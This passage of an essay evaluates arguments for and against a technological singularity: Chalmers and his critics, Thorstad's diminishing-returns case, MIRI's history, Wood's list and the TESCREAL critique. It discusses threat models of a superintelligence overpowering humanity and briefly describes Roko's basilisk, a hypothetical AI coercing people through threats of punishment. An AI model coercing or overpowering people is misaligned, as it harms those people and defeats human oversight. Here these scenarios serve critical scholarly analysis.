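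The word "proportionate" means little without a scale of intelligence, and no agreed scale covers people, mice and machines. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. This is reasonable, but critics and defenders can still disagree about which scales those are.

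Chalmers also restates the argument without using the word "intelligence". He needs only one ability, such as programming, that machines can use to increase it in their successors, and another, such as scientific reasoning, that rises with it. This answers Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. But Chalmers then has to show that the abilities people care about would rise with programming, which he finds easier to believe of science than of happiness.

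### What the commentators attacked

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers, with an introduction by Awret. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen favoured the idea of a singularity or were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit, as in the halving column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require each machine to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. He is right, but his reply adds little support for his conclusion. If returns diminish, his argument is still valid but has a false premise.

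A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain limits what anyone can learn. Chalmers says defenders of the argument can reply that designing AI is different. Machines escape the limits of the brain, but the parody still shows that people can use a skill to teach that same skill without causing an explosion.

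The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite objection, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and cultures keep developing, so ordinary growth would eventually reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that this rate would add only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and criticized it in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++, and he mocked the repeated phrase "absent defeaters", which he took to mean that each step holds unless something prevents it. Chalmers answers the complaint about definitions in his published article and partly answers the one about defeaters. He says he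 does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion almost trivial. For example, his argument fails if machines cannot design better machines.

But Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. This matters for testing the argument. If progress stopped because chip factories had become too expensive, a critic could say that Chalmers was wrong, and a defender could say that a defeater had occurred. Chalmers could prevent this dispute by saying beforehand which shortages count as defeaters.

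He thinks the most likely defeaters are decisions by people or machines not to build anything more intelligent. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. Supporters had neglected it as much as sceptics had.

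### The charge of fideism

Selmer Bringsjord, who studies logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, was one of the seven commentators who rejected the singularity. He also accused believers of fideism, first in a 2011 abstract with Alexander Bringsjord and then in a 2012 chapter that the two wrote with Paul Bello for Eden's *Singularity Hypotheses*. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, ask what could justify believing in something that is both momentous and unseen. They choose the claim that the singularity will happen within about a century, and describe three views of what such a belief requires:

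- Rationalists say that believers need a deductive proof or argument.
- Empiricists say that believers need to perceive the being or event directly.
- Fideists say that people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.

Each view has a strong, a moderate and a weak form. For instance, a strong rationalist demands a proof, while a moderate one accepts an argument that makes the conclusion evident.

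The authors take Good's paper as the classic source of the idea but criticize Chalmers's version. They say nobody can be certain that AI will reach human level. Human minds may be able to do things that no ordinary computer can, such as completing an infinite number of steps, and if engineers can build only ordinary computers, AI would never match people. They also complain that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from the human kind. The 2011 abstract also cites observational evidence against the singularity, saying that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use ordinary language.

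They conclude that believers are fideists, and that nobody should take fideists seriously in science or engineering. They do not conclude that the singularity won't happen, so they distinguish the belief's truth from its grounds more carefully than many critics do.

But their three views fit forecasts badly. Nobody can perceive a future event or prove that it will happen, so a strict rationalist or empiricist would have to reject every forecast, even one of tomorrow's weather. People judge forecasts by how probable the evidence makes them. Suppose someone gives the first of Chalmers's three premises a probability of 80 per cent, and gives each later one 80 per cent if those before it hold. Multiplying the three gives the conclusion a probability of about 51 per cent. That person has grounds to think superintelligence slightly more likely than not, but not to be certain of it.

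The chapter allows for degrees of support, using a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. But the authors' example about infinite steps shows only that Chalmers's first premise is not certain, and Chalmers never claimed it was. To place the premise low on the scale, they would need evidence that human minds have such powers.

In his response to Chalmers, Bringsjord also claimed that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and that superintelligence would require such a machine. Chalmers replied that if people are ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, which leaves plenty of room for greater intelligence within that class. He added that if human brains do exploit some more powerful process in nature, engineers might learn to exploit it too.

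Even if every objection in the chapter succeeded, the objections would show only that the argument for a singularity is weak, and a person who relies on a weak argument is mistaken but not a fideist. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* made a similar point, doubting that Bringsjord knew what "fideist" meant because he said that there were arguments for the singularity and set out to debunk them.

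Some people may still believe in the singularity on something like faith, such as those who have never looked at an argument for it or who stay just as confident after finding a serious flaw in one. A reader who commented on the 2011 abstract thought this was true of many people who "preach" the singularity but less so of those who study it as a possible event. Bringsjord and his co-authors examined arguments, so their work doesn't establish how common such faith is. To find out, researchers would have to ask believers for their reasons and see how they respond to objections.

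The remark about toddlers is also out of date. By 2026, AI systems could converse fluently on most subjects, which no toddler can do. Anyone who took machines' clumsiness with language as evidence against the singularity in 2011 should take their fluency as some evidence for it now.

### Two printed rebuttals

Two rebuttals follow the chapter. One is by Vernor Vinge and the other by Michael Anissimov, who was then the Singularity Institute's media director.

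Vinge agreed that pure rationalism cannot support belief in the singularity, but said that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. When people can't test a forecast by experiment, he recommended planning for several scenarios and watching for signs of which one is coming. He also said that a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's test would be superhuman if it ran much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superintelligence to involve much more than speed.

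This is a good answer to the complaint that believers never define their terms. Planning for scenarios is also sensible, but it justifies preparing for a singularity more than believing in one, just as a household can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Vinge accepted that some people in the field might be relying somewhat on faith. He didn't mind, because entrepreneurs without such faith would fail less often but would also lose or delay many innovations. He may be right about entrepreneurs, since most of them risk mainly their own and their investors' money. The same faith would be harder to defend in an official deciding how to regulate AI.

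Anissimov focused on the suggestion that human minds are more powerful than ordinary computers. He said that decades of cognitive science support the opposite view, and that most researchers see intelligence as a collection of fuzzy algorithms, which a computer can run. That gives him good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it does not show that it is certain. Bringsjord and his co-authors had denied that it is certain, so both sides could be right.

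Anissimov also explained his opponents' view psychologically, saying that people who feel humans are special have to look for supporting arguments afterwards. He compared them with those who once believed in an immaterial soul. Even if that describes some sceptics, here a defender of the singularity is also committing the genetic fallacy.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the growth assumption that the 2012 commentators skipped. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that these machines would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

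Thorstad thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that machine intelligence will not level off, because they are predicting something very unusual. Fast growth does not always last. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

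Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going. Thorstad says clever machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

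A single slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, none of which a clever program can make thousands of times faster overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

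Finally, Thorstad argues that machines' performance improves much more slowly than their hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

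Thorstad also has a good answer to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example concerns one moment very early in the history of computing, when researchers had made few of the easy discoveries. In the table above, the first gain is 20 in every column, so a large first gain does not show whether later gains will shrink. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer.

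Bostrom gives a fuller argument than Chalmers. In *Superintelligence*, he says that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of making progress ("recalcitrance"). Suppose a machine designs itself, so that effort rises in step with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in step with intelligence, it cancels the rise in effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, growth can become infinitely fast within a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

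To support the claim that systems become easier to improve, Bostrom supposes that their capability doubles every eighteen months while human effort stays roughly constant, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold. His reply undermines Bostrom's historical evidence, but it doesn't rule out that machines might later change the trend.

Thorstad's objections are weaker against Chalmers than against Bostrom. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards exponential growth as often too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so a thousandfold increase in twenty years would be fast enough for his argument.

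### Replies to Thorstad

Riley Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued about it. One said that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even if ideas keep getting harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and the extra output pays for more AI workers.

Thorstad's figure for semiconductors shows how this could happen. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21 times. If the effort needed rose eighteenfold, each doubling needed about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose that machines do the research, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do. The next doubling would then take a little over half as long as the last, even though ideas had become harder to find. If each doubling increased the machines' research by only 10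 per cent, each would take longer than the last. Diminishing returns therefore do not settle whether progress would speed up. Critics and defenders need to estimate how much more research machines could do with better hardware, and whether factories could keep up.

A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad had listed diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and had never called them decisive. The defender also said that the paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. That distinction is fair, since an economy could grow tenfold in a decade, as another reader imagined, while people remained in control of machines no smarter than themselves.

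Another reader thought Thorstad's point about bottlenecks proved too much, because bottlenecks had not stopped engineers from building machines far better than people at chess and Go. Researchers can also often make up for a shortage of one resource with another. If data run short, for example, they can use more computing power to generate data or find algorithms that need less. These are good reasons to doubt that any particular bottleneck is permanent. But a chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times on a computer, and this kind of practice can't replace the manufacturing needed to supply a machine with a better chip.

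The same reader argued that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. If so, far greater intelligence is possible, but the argument doesn't show how quickly machines would reach it. The table's three columns all start at the same point.

Thorstad's evidence from games is also weaker than it looks, for the reason Chalmers gave about scales. Elo points measure a chess player's strength, and each extra 400 points multiplies the player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Whether computers improved steadily or exponentially depends on whether Elo points or odds are taken as the measure of intelligence.

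One reader asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, could convince Thorstad. Critics ask believers the same question, and Thorstad partly answers it in his paper by inviting defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, which he says they have not yet done. The measures of AI performance that have since shown regular doublings might qualify, but he could reply that a score on a set of tasks is not intelligence, or that the gains came from developers' fast-growing budgets. For his test to be fair, he would have to say which measure he would accept.

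### Do critics discourage thought?

In his 2016 report, Amnon Eden wrote that criticism of worries about AI was unusual because it "delegitimises the debate". He said that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile computer sends robots to kill people. Ridiculing these plots does not address the argument of serious writers on the singularity, who reject that story. They worry about a machine that is as indifferent to people as motorway builders are to an anthill in their way.

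His evidence for this is thin. He cites only two examples of critics attributing film plots to serious authors, a 2014 article in The Guardian and a 2015 article on the technology site Ars Technica. He also reports that scientists and philosophers, including Stephen Hawking, had used films to illustrate the singularity, so some of the confusion came from people who took the idea seriously.

Eden is fairer to critics elsewhere in the report. He grants that they have made many valid arguments, and says that in 2009 it was still unclear what they were arguing against. Believers disagreed about what would cause the singularity, when it would happen, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. He says that some critics in *Singularity Hypotheses*, namely the philosopher Diane Proudfoot and Bringsjord and his co-authors, view the singularity as a religious idea. But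 he praises the physicist Eric Chaisson for a "powerful counterargument". Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but sees no reason to consider it more important than earlier leaps in the history of the universe.

The commentaries on Chalmers give better evidence than the press articles, because the commentators had all been invited to discuss a published argument. According to Chalmers, four of the seven outright sceptics expressed their doubts without really engaging with his argument. McDermott and Daniel Dennett said it was a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity, because other subjects mattered more. McDermott worried about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if the singularity had even a 1 per cent chance of happening within a century, at least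 a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

A few critics discouraged thought about the subject, although McDermott and Dennett did so in articles about it. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations, including faith and fame, for Chalmers's views on consciousness. But McDermott, Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky examined the premises in detail, and Thorstad went further than any of them.

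Ridicule could also keep people from writing about the singularity. Chalmers said that academics had largely neglected it and guessed that its highly speculative flavour might be responsible, which is a milder explanation than mockery. After his article appeared, the subject became respectable enough for journals to publish long arguments about it. By August 2026 the Australian National University's research portal listed 427 citations of the article. That count doesn't measure how many young philosophers avoided the subject for fear of looking foolish, so Eden could still be right about them. He would need their testimony, or evidence that departments had refused to hire people who worked on it.

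Eden himself comes close to dismissing dissent by telling readers that informed people mostly agree, which is another way to make sceptics look ignorant. He calls the impression that experts disagree about whether the subject matters "largely inaccurate", and says misinformation created "the illusion of a bitter dispute". Yet he concludes that the debate "has barely begun", and more than a quarter of the invited commentators on Chalmers rejected the singularity outright.

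The forum discussion of Thorstad's paper contains both kinds of discouragement. The paper's defender told critics to publish in leading economics journals, and said that otherwise "you should defer to the literature". One participant who expected explosive growth thought that economists would probably dismiss the idea as crazy and had little useful to contribute to it. Each was advising their own side that it had little to learn from the other, although the exchange had already produced a better account of diminishing returns than either Chalmers or Thorstad had given.

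## The Singularity Institute and its safeguards against dogmatism

One way to test the charge of dogmatism is to see whether the same believers change their minds over many years. The Singularity Institute and the online community around it have left a long written record. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to bring about a singularity as fast as possible. The institute now says people should stop developing AI altogether until they know how to make it safe.

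### What the Principles asked of believers

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. An earlier definition covered anyone who argued that technology would cause a singularity, but Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean people who act. He published the first version of the document at twenty and revised it in April 2001.

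Yudkowsky listed nine principles and made four of them part of his definition of a singularitarian. A singularitarian had to believe in the singularity, work for it, treat it as a natural event that people cause with technology, and be willing to share everyone else's fate. People who also saw the singularity as the fulfilment of a prophecy could take part, but he asked them to keep quiet about the prophecy. The last requirement excluded anyone who planned to copy their mind into a computer first and leave the rest of humanity behind.

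The other five principles described what he thought most members believed. They hoped for endless life and growth for everyone, valued intelligence above any ideology and recognised no leader. They thought humanity had to create a superintelligence before someone created a superweapon, and they opposed suppressing any technology, even a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky wrote that the principles "surely are not articles of faith" and that people could reject most of them and still be singularitarians. But by his definition, someone who concluded that nobody should ever build a superintelligence would no longer be a singularitarian, so the movement excluded that kind of dissent.

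His reasons for hurrying would also have been hard to overturn with evidence. He argued that delay would leave people now living to die of old age, and that enforcing it by coercion would push the research towards rogue states or terrorists. He thought humanity might still share the goal of creating a superintelligence even if it were certain to kill everyone, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Even strong evidence that it would cause extinction might therefore not have changed his mind.

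One passage is also relevant to the charge of complacency. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that because he was working to end all such evils permanently, he felt free of the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in a rich country. He was not idle, but someone who feels this way has less reason to ask whether giving money to a hospital would do more good.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

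In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky said he intended to spend his life bringing about the future he outlined there. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described the institute's long-term purpose as directly implementing the singularity.

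Part of his case for speed was an argument he had devised by 1997. He reconstructed it, and took it apart, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay of 2008. It went roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility cannot affect which action is best.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
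4. They have argued about that meaning for centuries without settling it, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
5. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right or wrong.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and U the value of an action if it does. The expected utility of the action is p × U + (1 − p) × 0, or pU. Every action's value is multiplied by the same p, so p cannot change which action has the highest expected utility.

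Yudkowsky's mistake comes at the end, where he leaves out the possibility that destroying humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway. He had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would be compelled to do it.

Yudkowsky then changed his mind in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether an AI would be benevolent and described how to design one that was. But he did not yet feel that he could really fail, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from 2008. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because a fatal accident doesn't seem real.

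In late 2002 he reviewed what his 1997 proposals would have done and decided that he had to stop. He had previously argued that careless projects would overtake careful ones that slowed down to work on safety. He now saw that beating careless rivals would achieve nothing if the winner's own machine killed everyone.

He writes that people in the field respected those who had code or said they were ready to write it, and that anyone who said "I'm not ready" lost status. By stopping, he gave up that respect and abandoned the purpose for which he had founded his institute, which is good evidence that arguments could change his mind.

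His account is less reliable about how it happened. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were present had corrected him once. He also says he had avoided revising his views for six years before 2002, and that he had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had not looked nearly as hard for flaws in his own. He wrote that people ask "Am I allowed to believe?" about claims they like and "Am I forced to believe?" about claims they dislike.

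One reader of his account asked how much such large errors had lowered his confidence in his current views, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Another complained that his position was "never put to the test". Nobody can fully test a claim about superintelligence before it exists, but people can test smaller claims along the way, as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* later invited readers to do.

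### Three ideas under one name

Yudkowsky also criticised how other believers argued. In his 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he complained that people mashed three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". For each idea, he distinguished a modest core claim from a bolder, strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
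|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The process runs away quickly and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

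The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. If the future after that arrival is absolutely unpredictable, the forecast is worthless. If superhuman machines take over the research, progress will outpace Moore's law and the forecast will be far too low. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because anyone who predicts that machines will rapidly become superintelligent is predicting part of a supposedly unpredictable future.

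He compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 1.1, one improvement would lead to about 117 in the fiftieth round after it. If it were 0.9, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all. The strong claim therefore depends on whether the average is above 1, which is the question about diminishing returns that Thorstad later pressed.

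Keeping the schools apart makes dogmatism easier to spot. If a believer cites smooth curves as evidence, then responds to a missed date by saying that nobody can predict a singularity, they have switched schools to avoid being wrong. Critics can be careless too. Yudkowsky was even more annoyed by people who had learned none of the three ideas, had heard only a rumour that some "crazy nerds" expected something huge, and dismissed it as "geek religion".

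### Does an unpredictable future excuse people from thinking?

If nobody can know what follows a singularity, believers may conclude that there is no point in analysing it. Critics who make this objection can find support in the Principles, where Yudkowsky claimed that what people believe about the singularity should make little difference to what they do. His examples of such beliefs ranged from the end of poverty to a private paradise for every person, and included the view that prediction is pointless, but none involved a bad outcome. Someone who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone should surely behave differently, so his claim discouraged people from asking whether it would, which he later considered the most important question.

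Defenders reply that a superintelligence would be only partly unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a beginner who cannot predict any of its moves can still confidently predict that she will lose. People can likewise reason about a superintelligence without knowing its plans. For example, it would need energy and materials, and it could not send signals faster than light.

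People can also study what happens before the horizon, including who builds the machine, what they train it to do and who checks their work. Even Vinge left room for further thought. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Vinge wrote that at a singularity "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

One weakness of the chess example is that the beginner knows Deep Blue's designers built it to win. People who don't know a superintelligence's goals can predict much less about what it will do, so a confident forecast of either paradise or extinction needs an argument about those goals. Complete ignorance would justify neither hurrying towards a singularity nor expecting the worst.

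### A warning against cults, and two tests of it

The community's main written safeguard is *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, which Yudkowsky published in December 2007. He began with press allegations that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics, and that one of them had banned a user on the grounds that anyone so productive must be a spy. If the allegations were true, Yudkowsky argued, ordinary human nature would explain them, because people in any group with an unusual goal tend to admire their leaders too much and distrust outsiders, even if the goal is good.

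He compared resisting this tendency to cooling a house in summer, which works only while the air conditioner is running. Naming a group after rationality, he argued, helps no more than putting up a sign that says "Cold!" He also thought members should ask how cultish their group is and where, much as scientists ask whether journals favour famous authors and whether hiding authors' names from reviewers helps. He considered it a mistake to treat whether a group is a cult as a yes-or-no question.

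The essay offered a warning but no procedures, and it made no one responsible for checking. One reader wondered whether people who discuss bias all day become more honest or just "more skilled at rationalising".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, said on its blog that the institute was not a strong choice for donors, though he said he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell, 2010). Two years later, he published a long critique on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts (Karnofsky, 2012). He argued that the institute's claims about its own importance were wrong and poorly supported, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He asked why its staff assumed that a powerful AI would act on its own, when it could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He also doubted that the staff were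 as exceptionally rational as they seemed to think, since they had few achievements that outsiders could judge.

Karnofsky also rejected a common argument for donating, that the institute deserved support if it had even a tiny chance of success. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives on average. Counting a trillion future people adds about a thousand more, and if the future population is large enough, donating to the institute outweighs donating to any other charity. But this argument makes the institute's competence almost irrelevant, so no criticism of its work could change the conclusion. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument. The institute's own representatives instead asked for support only if their arguments were strong and they worked effectively.

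Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and replied that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment on the critique, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted the admission as a significant point in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky later published longer replies, arguing among other things that an AI built as a tool would have dangers of its own.

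The institute accepted criticism of its management and its writing, but not of its central beliefs. It is much easier to admit that an organization is badly run than that its purpose is mistaken. Still, the staff had no duty to accept criticism they thought was wrong, and the exchange seems to have influenced both sides. By 2016 Karnofsky took the dangers of advanced AI much more seriously, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which he led, gave the institute $500,000 that year despite reservations about its research.

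The forum had handled an unwelcome idea much worse in July 2010. A member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, because the threat would give them a reason to help. People named the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, because only those who had heard the argument would be in danger. But once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did, so the argument needs an unusual theory of rational choice in which the machine gains by being the kind that carries out such threats. Even then, people could defeat the threat by ignoring it.

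Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on LessWrong for about five years. He later explained that ideas of this kind could harm readers and benefit nobody, so it hardly mattered whether the argument was true. That reasoning shielded the claim from examination. The ban made the basilisk famous, and anyone frightened by it could no longer read a refutation on the forum where they had met it.

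Yudkowsky had written the warning about administrators who silence people, but he was also the administrator who could delete posts. When he was the one alarmed, nobody else could apply the safeguard. But the ban covered only one subject, and during those years the forum's readers welcomed Karnofsky's attack on the institute itself, so the basilisk ban is poor evidence that the community suppressed criticism in general.

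### Wood's list of bad habits

David Wood, a British futurist, addressed his warnings to believers everywhere. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter of a book he published in 2022, he asks why more people don't take seriously the prospect of AGI within a few decades. He puts part of the blame on confusion and wishful thinking, which he compares to a shadow around the central idea. It has seven overlapping parts:

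- treating the date of the singularity as fixed
- treating its outcome as fixed
- exaggerating what is about to happen
- being complacent about the risks
- using the word "singularity" for too many different things
- opposing regulation on principle
- becoming so preoccupied with the singularity that other problems drop out of sight

Wood writes as an insider. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he says his business card describes him as a singularitarian. The Millennium Project's *The Singularity Principles*, which announces his book, says that people snigger and roll their eyes when the subject comes up, and that the shadow keeps them from seeing the real opportunities and risks. On this view, critics dismiss the whole subject because of the bad habits they notice.

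His list matches real cases. Kurzweil gives a fixed date, the Principles opposed regulation, and "Singularity paste" results from giving one word too many meanings. He is also right that a critic who refutes one date has not refuted Good's argument. But when the best-known believer announces a date, a critic who attacks dates is attacking the version of the idea that most people encounter. Other sceptics are not responding to the shadow. Thorstad, for instance, rejects an intelligence explosion because he expects diminishing returns, and a believer with none of the seven habits would still have to answer him.

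### What changed and what stayed the same

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its leaders had become pessimistic by 2020 about whether its research would succeed in time, and in 2023 it shifted much of its effort to warning the public. It now says that the default outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction, and that "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development until researchers know how to align such systems with human values.

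Yudkowsky and his colleagues reversed themselves twice. They first expected superintelligence to be good, then came to expect it to be fatal. In the Principles, Yudkowsky called it "suicide" to suppress the development of dangerous technologies, but his institute now asks for the development of AI to be suppressed. These reversals are a problem for critics who say that believers never change their minds. They don't prove that the written safeguards work, though, because Yudkowsky's first reversal came five years before he wrote his warning about cults.

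The belief that superintelligence is coming and will matter more than anything else this century survived both reversals. Keeping it was not necessarily dogmatic, because AI systems have improved much faster than most sceptics expected, giving believers little reason to drop it.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, a magazine close to the community, accused them in a review of failing to update their views, the fault Yudkowsky had confessed to in 2008. She thought they still relied on a sudden leap to superintelligence, an idea they had formed before modern machine learning, and had not explained why gradual progress would be just as deadly. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that their argument does not require a sudden leap. He argued that even if progress is gradual, people will at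 some point depend for the first time on a system that could overpower them, and they will have no chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

Harms is right about the logic, but gradual progress would also let researchers practise on many weaker systems first. The disagreement is then about whether lessons from systems that cannot overpower people will still apply to one that can. Experiments on successive systems could provide some evidence, so this question is more useful to debate than whether the authors are dogmatic.

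Another criticism concerns the community more than its arguments. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, also from 2025, said that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected posts on reasoning, "create the raw material for a cult". The article defends Yudkowsky himself, who keeps his distance from community organising, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. It attributes the problem partly to readers who arrive wanting an authority they can trust. This fits Yudkowsky's own warning that a cause can attract cultish followers without having a hidden flaw. But interviews about groups that went wrong cannot show whether such groups are more common among rationalists than in other movements that ask young people to help save the world.

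Critics still call the community insular, and some group it with related movements under the hostile acronym TESCREAL. They have a point, because the objections that get long answers tend to come from people close to the community. Karnofsky published on its forum, Collier edits a magazine that its members read, and Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at book length, had shared a blog with him. All three disagreed sharply with Yudkowsky, but they already knew his vocabulary and took the subject seriously. A stranger who finds the whole idea absurd may have equally good objections but receive much less attention.

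## The charge that the idea distracts from present harms and makes AI look inevitable

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday on the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for seven overlapping ideologies, including singularitarianism. They think these ideologies led companies to try to build AGI. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both give these companies an excuse for the harm their products do now. They also object that the field treats AGI as a goal nobody needs to question, which is close to treating it as inevitable.

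### Seven ideologies in one word

Torres coined the acronym and explained it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in 2023, before the paper appeared.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress |
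| Singularitarianism | A singularity will help to bring about a future of abundance |
| Cosmism | People will merge with their technology and go far beyond present science |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason much better than they do |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Most people who will ever live may live in the far future, so improving it is a top priority |

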